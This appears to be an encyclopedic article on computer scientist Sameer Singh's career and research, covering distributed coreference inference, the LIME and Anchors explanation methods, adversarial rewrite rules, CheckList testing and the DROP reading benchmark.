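# Sameer Singh: his career and research from UMass Amherst to UC Irvine

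## Education and doctoral research at UMass Amherst

Sameer Singh is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Irvine. He works on machine learning and on natural language processing (NLP), the building of computer systems that handle human language. His best-known contributions are LIME and CheckList, two methods for explaining and testing the behaviour of machine-learning models. His doctoral research was on a different problem, extracting facts from text collections too large for a single computer to process in reasonable time.

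| Year | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 2004 | Engineering degree, University of Delhi |
| 2007 | Master's degree, Vanderbilt University |
| 2013–2016 | Postdoctoral researcher, University of Washington |
| May 2014 | PhD, University of Massachusetts Amherst |
| 2016 | Joins the University of California, Irvine |
| 2021 | Associate professor, Irvine |
| 2024 | Professor, Irvine |

Singh's first listed publication, written at Vanderbilt with Julie Adams in 2006, is about transferring learned behaviour between tasks, with a demonstration on several robots. He also co-authored two 2007 studies of how parts of the Linux source code depend on one another. The main test problem of his doctorate was telling apart people who share a name. One of his largest experiments used author names from dblp, a large computer science bibliography, which lists him as *Sameer Singh 0001* because it includes two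 other people of that name, one of them at Loughborough University.

### McCallum's laboratory

Singh's supervisor at Amherst was Andrew McCallum, who ran the Information Extraction and Synthesis Laboratory. Information extraction means turning free text into structured records of people, places, organisations and the relations between them. McCallum had worked on it in industry before Singh arrived, first leading the creation of Cora, an early search engine for research papers, and then as vice president of research and development at WhizBang Labs, a start-up of 170 people that extracted information from the web.

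An extraction system usually works as a pipeline. Separate programs find the names in a text, decide whether each name is a person or a company, look for relations, and group the names that refer to the same entity. Each program treats the previous one's best guess as correct, so early mistakes carry through to later steps. Singh instead worked on combining many of these decisions in one graphical model, a probability distribution over many variables, written as a network of local scores. Each variable represents a decision, such as the type of a name. Each local score, called a factor, measures how well the values of a few variables fit together. The probability of a complete set of decisions is proportional to the exponential of the sum of its scores.

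In 2009 McCallum, Karl Schultz and Singh published FACTORIE, a toolkit for building such models. Its distinctive idea is the "imperatively defined" factor graph, in which the programmer writes ordinary code that creates factors as needed during the computation, instead of writing out the whole network. This is important for the problems Singh worked on, because the relevant factors depend on the current state of the answer and the full network could be exponentially large.

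In his dissertation, *Scaling MCMC Inference and Belief Propagation to Large, Dense Graphical Models* (2014), Singh credited McCallum with an "infectious optimism seemingly in the face of all evidence to the contrary". The other members of his committee were Ben Marlin, David Jensen and Michael Zink. He named Sebastian Riedel and Greg Druck, older members of the laboratory, as mentors, and Riedel became a frequent co-author. He also thanked Carlos Guestrin, with whom he was already working in Washington.

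Singh spent summers as an intern at Yahoo, Google and Microsoft, and work from each internship appears in his publications. At Yahoo he worked with Dustin Hillard, and in 2010 they published a method for extracting entities from text advertisements. His hosts at Google were Amarnag Subramanya and Fernando Pereira, who co-authored the coreference paper described below. At Microsoft he worked with Thore Graepel on deriving probabilistic models automatically from the structure of a relational database. Singh wrote that the internships taught him the importance of real-world application. Yahoo also gave him its Key Scientific Challenges award and a Search and Mining award. He held a fellowship from the UMass Graduate School and was a runner-up for Facebook's PhD fellowship.

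### Which Kevin Smith?

A mention is a name or phrase in a text, and an entity is the person or thing it refers to. Cross-document coreference is the task of grouping mentions from many documents so that each group refers to one entity. Singh began working on this task at Google. He, Subramanya and colleagues presented a first version of the work, *Distributed MAP Inference for Undirected Graphical Models*, at a workshop in 2010, and the full account followed a year later.

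*Large-Scale Cross-Document Coreference Using Distributed Inference and Hierarchical Models* (Singh, Subramanya and colleagues, 2011) opens with ten mentions of people from the *New York Times*. Nine contain the name Kevin Smith. These refer to several people, including the filmmaker who plays Silent Bob, an actor from the series *Xena*, a running back drafted by the Detroit Lions, a Dallas cornerback, a firefighter and a political scientist. The tenth mention is "Lovebug Starski", the stage name of a rapper who was also called Kevin Smith. A program that groups identical names would therefore merge different people and fail to link the rapper's stage name to his real name.

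There are too many possible groupings to try them all. Ten mentions can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and twenty in more than 51 trillion. The intended scale was twenty years of news articles, with billions of mentions.

Their model scores a grouping by adding up a score for each pair of mentions. For each pair, the program computes how similar the words around the two mentions are and subtracts a fixed threshold. If the mentions are in the same group, it adds the result to the total (the affinity score). If they are in different groups, it adds the negative of the result (the repulsion score). Grouping similar mentions together therefore raises the total, and separating them lowers it.

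To search for a good grouping, the program uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a way to explore a distribution by proposing small random changes and accepting or rejecting each. Here a proposal picks one mention and moves it to another entity. Suppose mention *l* moves from a source entity *S* to a target entity *T*. The logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability is then:

(affinity of *l* with the mentions in *T*) + (repulsion between *l* and the mentions left in *S*) − (affinity of *l* with the mentions left in *S*) − (repulsion between *l* and the mentions in *T*)

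In an example with invented numbers, a mention of Kevin Smith's film *Dogma* is in a group with two football mentions, and the program proposes moving it to a group that holds only the Silent Bob mention. The threshold is 0.3, and the *Dogma* mention has a similarity of 0.6 to the Silent Bob mention and of 0.1 and 0.2 to the football mentions. Its affinity with the new group is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and its repulsion from that group is −0.3. Its affinity with the old group is (0.1 − 0.3) + (0.2 − 0.3) = −0.3, and its repulsion from that group is 0.3. The change is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.2, which makes the new grouping about 3.3 times as probable as the old one.

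The program always accepts a move that improves the grouping. It accepts a move that worsens the grouping with a probability equal to the ratio, so it would accept the reverse move about 30% of the time. This lets the search leave poor groupings. A "temperature" setting makes worsening moves rarer as the run goes on, because the aim is to end at the single best grouping.

### Spreading the search over many machines

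The calculation above needed three other mentions, and would have needed the same three if the collection had held a million more, because every score that does not involve *l* and one of the two groups cancels out. Singh and colleagues built their parallel method on this fact. If one proposal moves a mention of a footballer between two entities and another moves a mention of a firefighter between two different entities, the proposals share no scores. Their order therefore makes no difference, and two machines can accept or reject them at the same time without exchanging data.

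The system requires all mentions of an entity to be on the same machine. It distributes whole entities across the machines, and each machine runs its own proposals for a fixed number of steps. The system then collects the results and redistributes the entities, because a mention can only move between entities on the same machine.

That restriction is severe because two given entities rarely land on the same machine. If the system assigns entities at random to 500 machines, two particular entities share a machine in one round out of 500 on average, which gives them about a 4% chance of meeting over 20 rounds, the number used in the largest test. Two entities that each hold some of the same person's mentions could easily stay separate for the whole run. Singh and his coauthors therefore added a layer of super-entities, which are clusters of similar entities. The system sends all members of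 a super-entity to the same machine, so the entities most likely to need to exchange mentions can do so.

They also added a layer of sub-entities below the entities. A sub-entity is a small cluster of very similar mentions that the program moves in a single step. Without this layer, the program would have to move twenty misplaced mentions one by one, proposing a good move at random each time, and in a large collection most random moves are bad. The program infers both extra layers with the same sampling method it uses for entities, holding two levels fixed while it samples the third.

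The researchers tested the layers on 25,000 *New York Times* mentions of 50 people, replacing every name with an X so that only the context remained. With 50 machines, either layer alone reached the plain model's accuracy in roughly a tenth of the time, and using both was faster and more accurate still. Adding machines to the plain model also helped, with diminishing returns. The researchers set the threshold so that the program would find the right number of people, which would not be known in practice.

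### The Wikipedia test

The group needed a much bigger collection with known answers for a realistic trial, but none existed, so they made one from hyperlinks. When a web page links a name to a Wikipedia article, the linked text is a mention, the surrounding paragraph is its context, and the article's title identifies the entity. After filtering, the collection held 1,567,028 mentions of 43,928 entities, with at most 6,096 mentions of any one entity.

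To remove noise, the researchers discarded links whose text differed greatly from the article's title, such as "President" pointing to the page on Barack Obama. This made the task somewhat easier, since such mentions are among the hardest to match to the right entity. They are also common in real news archives.

They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of answers that are correct) with recall (the share of correct answers that were found). The main variant, B-cubed F1, calculates both for each mention. Precision is the share of the mention's group that refers to the same entity, and recall is the share of that entity's mentions that the group contains. Pairwise F1 treats every pair of mentions as one decision, which gives the largest entities much more weight. The entity with 6,096 mentions contributes more than 18 million pairs.

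Singh and colleagues compared their model with one that grouped identical strings and with Subsquare, a distributed clustering method that received the same similarities between mentions. They started the new model from the string-matching result and ran it for 20 rounds of 10 million proposals, on 100 machines and then on 500. It reached a better answer sooner with 500 machines.

| Method | B-cubed precision | B-cubed recall | B-cubed F1 | Pairwise F1 |
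|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 82.7 | 43.8 | 57.3 | 41.5 |
| Subsquare | 87.6 | 51.4 | 64.8 | 43.0 |
| Singh and colleagues | 89.4 | 62.5 | 73.7 | 51.4 |

The authors reported 38% less error than string matching, with the distance from a perfect score falling from 42.7 points to 26.3. Against Subsquare, the stronger competitor, the same calculation gives a reduction of about 25%. This is still a large gain, and most of it comes from recall, because the model grouped many mentions that the other methods had left separate. For each mention, it still missed on average more than a third of the other mentions of the same entity.

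### The dissertation

In his dissertation, Singh generalises from this one system. His central claim is that distributed computing, together with approximations that exploit sparsity, lets inference scale to complex models with millions of variables. Sparsity here means that only some of the scores, variables and possible values strongly influence the answer at any moment, and that a program can discover which ones as it runs. Earlier researchers had mostly made large problems tractable by simplifying the model, for example by treating each document as independent. Singh wanted to keep the complex model and reduce the computation.

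To decide whether a mention belongs to an entity with thousands of mentions, ordinary MCMC compares it with all of them. In *Monte Carlo MCMC* (2012), Singh, Wick and McCallum pointed out that most of these comparisons are unnecessary. A reader can conclude that "USA" is a country, for example, without reading every mention of it. Their program reduces computation by drawing a random sample of the relevant scores and estimating the total from it. The sample can be a fixed share, or it can grow until the estimate is precise enough, so that doubtful cases get more comparisons than clear ones.

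They tried it on about five million author names from dblp. Ordinary MCMC examined 1.4 billion scores to reach a B-cubed F1 of 80%. The adaptive version needed 107 million at its best setting, a speedup of about 13 times, while the best fixed share gave a speedup of nearly 10 times. These speedups are measured in scores examined, as a stand-in for running time. The speedup was about 7 times on a set of 1,295 citations.

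The dissertation includes a proof that estimated scores break detailed balance, the condition that normally guarantees that an MCMC run will settle on the intended distribution. With very small samples, the program got stuck at low accuracy. Singh advised using the approximation early in a run, when almost any progress is useful, and then switching to exact scores.

Singh also worked on the pipeline problem with Riedel, Jiaping Zheng and Brian Martin. They built a single model for three tasks within a document: tagging each mention with a type, finding relations between mentions, and grouping mentions that refer to the same entity. The tasks constrain one another. Two mentions of one entity must have the same type, and some relations hold only between certain types, such as a person and a company. The resulting network is too dense for belief propagation, the standard alternative to MCMC,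 in which variables and factors pass messages about probable values until the messages settle. The group therefore fixed a variable temporarily once one of its values became probable enough. Each fixed variable simplifies the network around it and reduces the computation needed for the next round of messages.

On 443 news documents, a pipeline of separate models tagged 80.23% of mentions correctly. Joining tagging with coreference raised this to 81.24%, joining it with relations raised it to 81.77%, and joining all three raised it to 82.69%. Coreference also improved from 76.34 to 78.50 in B-cubed F1, and relations from 54.05 to 55.39 in F1. The gains are modest, amounting to about an eighth of the tagging errors, and the researchers gave the program the correct boundaries of every mention. But the improvement in tagging supports the argument for joint models, because tagging is the first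 step of a pipeline and normally can't use information from the later steps.

Singh also addressed a weakness of the 2011 system, which works in rounds, so every machine has to wait for the slowest one before the next reshuffle. In a simulation with unequal machines and workloads, 30 machines working in rounds were only about 3 times as fast as one, compared with about 27 times when each machine took a new job as soon as it was free. The simulation left out communication overhead, so the real difference could be smaller. In his alternative design, a central list records which variables are in use, and each machine locks the ones it needs, works on them and releases them.

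Singh acknowledged several limitations in his thesis. The evidence is mainly experimental. He could prove that the distributed sampler samples from the correct distribution when the machines receive random portions of the model, but he had no such proof for the super-entity scheme, which works much better in practice. He did not expect speed to rise in proportion to the number of machines, since adding machines further restricts which moves each can propose. He also did not analyze whether the method of fixing confident variables converges. Apart from synthetic tests, all the experiments were on language and information extraction, although the algorithms are general. The joint model handled one document at a time, while the system that covered a whole collection handled only coreference. Singh listed combining these two main lines of research as future work.

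## The postdoc at Washington and the work with Guestrin and Ribeiro

Singh moved to the University of Washington in Seattle in 2013, while still finishing his dissertation, and joined the group of Carlos Guestrin, the university's Amazon Professor of Machine Learning. Guestrin was also co-founder and chief executive of Dato, a machine-learning company formerly called GraphLab, according to his speaker biography for the conference MLconf. Singh called him an invaluable mentor in the change from graduate student to researcher with his own agenda. Singh also worked with Ben Taskar, another machine-learning researcher, in the last months of Taskar's life.

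One of Singh's early projects, close to his doctoral work, was on conditional random fields. These graphical models predict a group of connected outputs from one input, such as a label for every word in a sentence. Their local scores are usually weighted sums of hand-designed features. *Gradient Boosting for Conditional Random Fields* (Chen, Singh and Guestrin, 2014) instead uses gradient boosting to build the scoring functions automatically, adding many small functions one after another, each chosen to reduce the remaining error.

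Effective boosting methods use second derivatives of the error to decide how large each step should be. When outputs are independent, one second derivative per score is enough. In a conditional random field the outputs depend on one another, so the program would also need one for every pair of scores, which takes too long to compute. The researchers instead multiplied each score's second derivative by a factor, γ, large enough to account for its links to all the other scores. They proved that the dependence between two outputs shrinks exponentially with the distance between them, which lets the program calculate γ quickly. When outputs are independent, γ is 2 and the method is identical to the older LogitBoost. As the outputs become more dependent, γ grows and the program takes smaller steps. Chen, Singh, Taskar and colleagues published the final version as *Efficient Second-Order Gradient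 Boosting for Conditional Random Fields* (2015).

In another 2015 paper, Singh, Sanchez, Rocktäschel and Riedel trained readable rules to imitate, and so explain, a model that people could not interpret. Such rules describe the whole model at once. Singh next worked with Marco Tulio Ribeiro, a doctoral student he and Guestrin advised together, according to Ribeiro's biography in Data Skeptic's *Anchors as Explanations*. The three tried to explain one prediction at a time.

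### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It treats the model as a black box, which means that it only needs to send inputs and read outputs. Its result is a local explanation, an account of why the model made one particular prediction. The method has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting random words from a text.
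2. Ask the black-box model for its prediction on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the predictions, with the closest copies counting most.

The simple model is the explanation. For text, it is a short list of words, each with a number showing how strongly it raised or lowered the prediction. For images, the program divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and greys out some at random instead of deleting words.

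The objective is:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

with

L(f, g, πₓ) = the sum, over all altered copies, of πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The input whose prediction needs explaining |
| f | The black-box model |
| G, g | The family of simple models allowed, and one member of it |
| z | An altered copy of x, in the form that f accepts |
| z′ | The same copy as a list of ones and zeros, showing which words or patches are present |
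| πₓ(z) | The closeness of z to x, equal to exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how fast closeness falls |
| L | The weighted error of g as an imitation of f near x |
| Ω(g) | A penalty for complexity, which here is infinite if g uses more than K words and zero otherwise |
| ξ(x) | The explanation |

In an example with invented numbers, a model scores reviews from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive) and gives "not bad" a score of 0.8. Deleting one word leaves either "not", which the model scores at −0.1, or "bad", which it scores at −0.8. The usual distance for text, cosine distance, is 0.29 between the phrase and either single word. If σ is 0.35, each single word has a closeness of about 0.5, while the full phrase has a closeness of 1. With K set to 2, the program looks for a number *n* for "not" and a number *b* for "bad" that minimise:

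(0.8 − n − b)² + 0.5(−0.1 − n)² + 0.5(−0.8 − b)²

The solution is *n* = 0.58 and *b* = −0.12. According to this explanation, "not" raised the score a lot and "bad" lowered it slightly. But the simple model matches the original poorly. It gives "not" alone a score of 0.58, when the real score is −0.1, because the effect comes from the two words together and a separate number for each word cannot express that. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and proposed showing the user a measure of how well the simple model fits the altered copies.

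For longer texts, the program first selects the K most useful words with Lasso, a regression method that sets most weights to zero, and then fits weights for those words. Using 5,000 altered copies, it took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. Explaining one by Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

A single explanation can't show whether a whole model is sound, and few people will read hundreds. The paper therefore includes SP-LIME, which selects a small set of examples for the user to review. It gives each feature an importance based on its weights across all the explanations. Then it repeatedly adds the example whose explanation covers the most important features not yet shown, so that the user doesn't keep seeing the same features.

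### Tests with people

Many of the experiments used messages from online newsgroups about Christianity and atheism. A classifier trained on them was right 94% of the time on held-out messages, but LIME's explanations listed words from message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

The researchers trained a second classifier after removing many such features by hand. It scored lower than the original on the newsgroup test, 88.6% against 94.0%, so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the original. But the second classifier was more accurate on a new collection of 819 web pages per class, scoring 69.0% against 57.3%.

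Participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who were not machine-learning experts, saw explanations from both classifiers for six documents, with six words in each explanation. They then chose the classifier they expected to work better in the real world. The researchers compared LIME with a simpler "greedy" method, which removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. They tested each method with random and SP selection of documents, using 100 people for each of the four combinations. Participants were good at finding the better classifier in all four. They did best with LIME and SP selection, but the success of the greedy method suggests that much of the benefit came from seeing any reasonable explanation.

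In another test, Mechanical Turk workers improved the worse classifier by marking words it should ignore. Ten people each produced a new classifier in the first round. In each of the next two rounds, five new people worked on every classifier from the round before, so the last round produced 250. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers never saw those pages. Each chain of three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work.

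In the best-known test, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers then showed ten predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Afterwards the students saw the same images with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts the classifier relied on.

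| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the researchers noted that the sample was small. The study had no control group that looked at the images twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway.

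The paper won the Audience Appreciation Award at KDD 2016, a data-mining conference, according to the *Paper Awards* list kept by UCI NLP, Singh's later group at Irvine. A companion paper by the same three authors, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, won the best paper award at a workshop that year.

### Criticism of LIME

A common criticism is that LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction. The two-word example above has only three non-empty versions, so a program can try them all. A review with 30 different words has more than a billion, and LIME tries a few thousand at random. Another run tries different versions and can produce different numbers, or even a different list of words. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this variation because versions far from the original count for little, but they left how many versions are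 enough to future work.

Singh also contributed to the criticism with *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), written with his student Dylan Slack and others. They found that explanations from LIME and from SHAP, a related method, can mislead people about what a model relies on. Slack, Hilgard, Singh and Lakkaraju responded to such doubts by trying to report how reliable an explanation is. Their 2021 paper, *Reliable Post Hoc Explanations: Modeling Uncertainty in Explainability*, is listed in ML Anthology's *Singh, Sameer*.

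Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin raised a further objection to their own method, LIME. Its explanations are local, and readers can't tell from them where they stop applying. Someone who learns that "not" raised the score of "not bad" might expect it to raise the score of "not good" as well.

### Anchors

Singh left for Irvine in 2016 and continued working with Ribeiro and Guestrin. They answered the objection with *Anchors*. An anchor is an if-then rule under which the model almost always makes the same prediction, whatever else the input contains. For example, if a review contains both "not" and "bad", the model will almost always classify it as positive. If either word is missing, the rule does not apply.

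In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) defined two measures for a rule. Precision is the probability that the model makes the same prediction on altered inputs that satisfy the rule. Coverage is the share of altered inputs to which the rule applies. The program looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those that, with high probability, meet a precision threshold, which they set at 95%. An early version, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), looked for the shortest such rule instead.

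The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each stage. To save queries, the program samples most heavily where it is unclear which candidates are best. In one example, a model predicted whether released prisoners would be re-arrested. One anchor for its predictions covered prisoners who were male, black and unmarried, had one to five prior offences, and had committed a crime that was not against property. The researchers concluded that the model would be unfair if used for bail decisions.

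They compared the two kinds of explanation in a study of 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. After seeing explanations, the students had to predict what a model would do on new cases, and they could answer "I don't know". Two tasks used tables of personal data, and two used questions about an image. These are the results after one explanation:

| Task | Correct when answering: LIME | Correct when answering: anchors | Cases answered: LIME | Cases answered: anchors |
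|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Re-arrest | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| First image | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Second image | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

On the first image, students with LIME did slightly worse than they had with no explanation (61.5%). Students with anchors also answered faster, and 21 of the 26 preferred them, but they answered only about half as many cases as students with LIME. Multiplying accuracy by the share of cases answered suggests that LIME users gave more correct answers in total on every task, but also many more wrong ones on three of the four. Anchors are therefore the better choice when avoiding confident mistakes matters more than answering more cases. Results on the tables changed with a second explanation, after which LIME users were slightly more accurate than anchor users on income (89.9% against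 87.4%) and much less accurate on re-arrest (72.9% against 95.8%).

The method works badly near a model's decision boundary, where almost any change to the input alters the prediction. One anchor for a person's predicted income needed nine conditions, including age, race, education and occupation, so it applied to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that LIME may be preferable in such cases. The Alan Turing Institute also lists drawbacks including the computation required for extensive sampling and the need to divide continuous values such as age into ranges.

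Researchers still use and extend both methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, presents them as the two basic designs for imitating a model locally, one with a linear model and the other with a rule, and calls Anchors a widely used baseline. *MAnchors* (2025) reduces the computation Anchors needs by reusing and adapting earlier rules. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) converts anchors into importance scores so that a program can combine them with other explanations. For example, a condition that only a tenth of the data satisfies gets a score of 0.9.

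### Rewrites that keep the meaning

Explanations help people examine predictions a model has already made. The three researchers next looked for errors that appear only when someone phrases the input differently. An adversarial example is an input changed so that a model errs, although a person would see no reason for a different answer. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) generated such examples with a program that uses translation models to paraphrase a sentence, then keeps the paraphrases that preserve its meaning but change the tested model's answer.

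It then turns individual rewrites into general replacement rules. It keeps rules that nearly always preserve meaning, cause many model errors and don't duplicate one another. One rule changes "What is" to "What's". Another adds a second question mark, which made a question-answering model fail on 3% of the questions it had answered correctly. Changing "How long is the Rhine?" to "How long is the Rhine??" changed the model's answer from 1,230 km to more than 1,050,000.

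The researchers asked 26 people with training in machine learning or NLP to write their own rules for two models. They then had the same people review the program's rules and accept only those that preserved meaning. On questions about images, the experts' rules reversed 3.0% of the model's correct answers, and the accepted rules reversed 14.2%. On film reviews, the figures were 3.3% and 10.9%. Reviewing the program's rules also took less time than writing new ones.

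People still had to judge the program's rules. The experts accepted only about 9 of its 20 rules for image questions, compared with 17 of 20 for reviews. After retraining on rewritten examples, the image model's error rate on a test set made with the accepted rules fell from 12.6% to 1.4%, and the review model's fell from 12.6% to 3.4%, with little change in ordinary accuracy. The paper received an honorable mention for best paper at ACL 2018, the main NLP conference.

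### CheckList

These rules test one weakness, sensitivity to wording. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro et al., 2020) introduced CheckList, which extends the approach to a broad set of language skills. It borrows the idea of behavioral testing from software engineering, where testers check what a program does without looking at its code. Ribeiro had by then moved to Microsoft Research, and Tongshuang Wu of the University of Washington had joined the collaboration.

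CheckList is a grid. The rows are capabilities: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typing errors, named entities, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference, who did what to whom, and logic. The columns are three types of test:

- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple examples with known answers.
- An *invariance test* changes something that should not affect the answer, such as a place name in a complaint.
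- A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

The last two types don't need labelled data, because they compare the model's answers before and after a change.

One negation test uses the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." The program fills the slots from lists of words and produces sentences such as "I didn't love the food." All of them should count as negative. Google's commercial sentiment service failed on 76.4% of them. Part of its grid, with failure rates, looked like this:

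| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Named entities | 0.0% | 20.8% | – |
| Negation | 76.4% | – | – |

The 34.6% comes from adding phrases such as "You are lame." to tweets about airlines, which often made the service score them as more positive. Microsoft's and Amazon's services also failed many of the tests. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, failed simple negation tests too, although they were more than 90% accurate on benchmark sentences that contained negation. Given a text such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is", a reading-comprehension model wrongly picked the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time, but with the sexes reversed it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time. The researchers warned that passing the fairness tests does not prove that a model is fair. The commercial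 results date from November 2019, with similar ones in April 2020, so they describe systems much older than today's.

Two studies examined whether CheckList helps other people find errors. In one, the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service spent about five hours with the method. They came up with roughly 30 tests and implemented about 20 of them. They found many previously unknown bugs in a product they had already tested extensively, and wanted to adopt the method. This is encouraging evidence from experienced users, but the researchers helped write the tests, and the paper doesn't report how many bugs were found.

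The other study was more controlled. Eighteen people with NLP experience, eight from industry and ten from universities, had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. The researchers divided them into three groups of six, and the participants rated the severity of the problems they found.

| Average per person | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
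| Tests created | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list of capabilities accounted for most of the increase in bugs found. Templates multiplied the number of examples but helped each person find less than one additional bug on average. Because the severity ratings were subjective, the researchers asked someone who had written no tests to rate the bugs again, and the totals were nearly identical.

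CheckList won the best paper award at ACL 2020. In a 2022 workshop paper, *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates Is Unreliable*, Singh, Preethi Seshadri and Pouya Pezeshkpour argued against relying on templates, one of CheckList's main tools, to measure social bias.

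## The UC Irvine group, the Allen Institute for AI and Singh's students

Singh became an assistant professor at Irvine in 2016. He had worked with more than one group in Seattle; a University of Washington page also lists him among the former postdocs of Luke Zettlemoyer, an NLP researcher there. An O'Reilly author note from that period, *Sameer Singh*, describes his research as large-scale, interactive machine learning and NLP. The group he built at Irvine, UCI NLP, now describes its work as "Probing, explaining, and fixing how language models fail."

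An early example of that interest in failures is *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017), in which Singh and his students Zhengli Zhao and Dheeru Dua looked for realistic inputs that cause a model to make mistakes. Small random changes usually turn a sentence into nonsense, so the researchers used a generative adversarial network, which learns to turn lists of numbers into realistic images or sentences. They found the numbers corresponding to an input, then searched nearby numbers for a new image or sentence that changed the tested model's prediction. They tried this on image classification, translation and textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

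### The arrangement with AI2

The group's closest outside partner was the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle started by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. According to UC Irvine, AI2 paid for graduate researchers at the university, and its own researchers worked alongside them in Donald Bren Hall, the computer science department's building. The university also hosted AI2 interns.

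Matt Gardner, a senior research scientist at AI2, moved to Irvine and became a visiting scholar at the university. Years earlier, he had posted a public note on Singh's 2011 coreference paper, praising it but wondering whether its scores were high because the researchers had discarded the hardest links.

In UC Irvine's *ICS Partnership with Allen Institute for AI Advances Machine Learning* (2019), Singh described the shared goal as "getting machines to read". Gardner recalled that Paul Allen had wanted a computer that could read a college biology textbook and discuss it. The team started with single paragraphs and planned to move on to longer texts.

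Singh was an Allen Fellow from 2021 to 2023. The institute still had a programme at Irvine in February 2022, according to Wikipedia's *Allen Institute for AI*. Gardner later moved to Microsoft but still published with Singh and his students in 2023.

### DROP

The first joint project was a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for scoring and comparing systems. By 2018, programs matched people on the most popular reading tests. Many questions in those tests took little understanding, because a program could answer them by finding the phrase in the passage that best resembled the question. *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019), short for Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs, introduced a test in which finding the right phrase is usually only the first step. Its questions also require operations such as counting, sorting, addition and subtraction.

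According to one passage, *Untitled* (1981), a painting by Jean-Michel Basquiat, sold for $16.3 million, well above its high estimate of $12 million. The question is how much more the painting sold for than the estimate. The answer, $4.3 million, is not in the passage. The answer from BiDAF, an established reading-comprehension model, was "$16.3 million".

The researchers took passages from Wikipedia, favouring summaries of American football games and articles on history because these contain many numbers and events. Workers on Mechanical Turk then wrote questions about the passages, and could submit only those that the BiDAF model, running in the background, got wrong. This kept out easy questions, but it also partly explains why similar models score low on DROP.

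The final version of *DROP* has 96,567 questions. Its F1 score measures how many words a system's answer shares with the expected answer, relative to the length of both, and an answer with the wrong number gets zero. The best existing system, based on BERT, scored 32.7. The human score of 96.4 came from the paper's authors, who knew better than most readers what form an answer should take.

The researchers also built their own model, which scored 47.0. It can answer by copying words from the passage, copying words from the question, giving a count from 0 to 9, or doing arithmetic. For arithmetic, it gives each number in the passage a plus sign, a minus sign or a zero, then adds up the results. In the Basquiat example, the correct choice is plus for 16.3 million, minus for 12 million and zero for 1981.

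Training this model was difficult because the workers had supplied answers without calculations. If the answer is 4 and the passage contains 10, 7, 6 and 3, the calculation could be 10 − 6 or 7 − 3. The researchers' program found the calculations that gave the right answer and trained the model to raise their combined probability. Some of those calculations reached it only by coincidence, so some of the training was misleading. The model also could not multiply or divide.

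### Where models stand on DROP now

Current models score much higher than these. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports an F1 of 88.7 on DROP for the largest model in its series, before the final training that turns it into an assistant. The older DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 88.2. The gap was much larger on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, where the newer model scored 55.2% and the older one 28.3%, so DROP is of little use for judging which of today's models is better.

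Faulty questions probably explain much of the remaining gap to a perfect score. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave 250 randomly chosen DROP questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 41 as badly written or ambiguous and corrected the answers to 6 others. These faults caused 77% of the models' errors on the original sample. The sample may contain more faulty questions, since the researchers did not inspect those on which every model agreed with the official answer.

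On the 209 questions they kept, OpenAI's o1 made no mistakes at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-4o made 3 or 4, depending on the version, and the weakest model tested made 25. Three models also had trouble ordering events, one of the skills DROP tests. When asked which of two events happened second, they named the first event more than 85% of the time.

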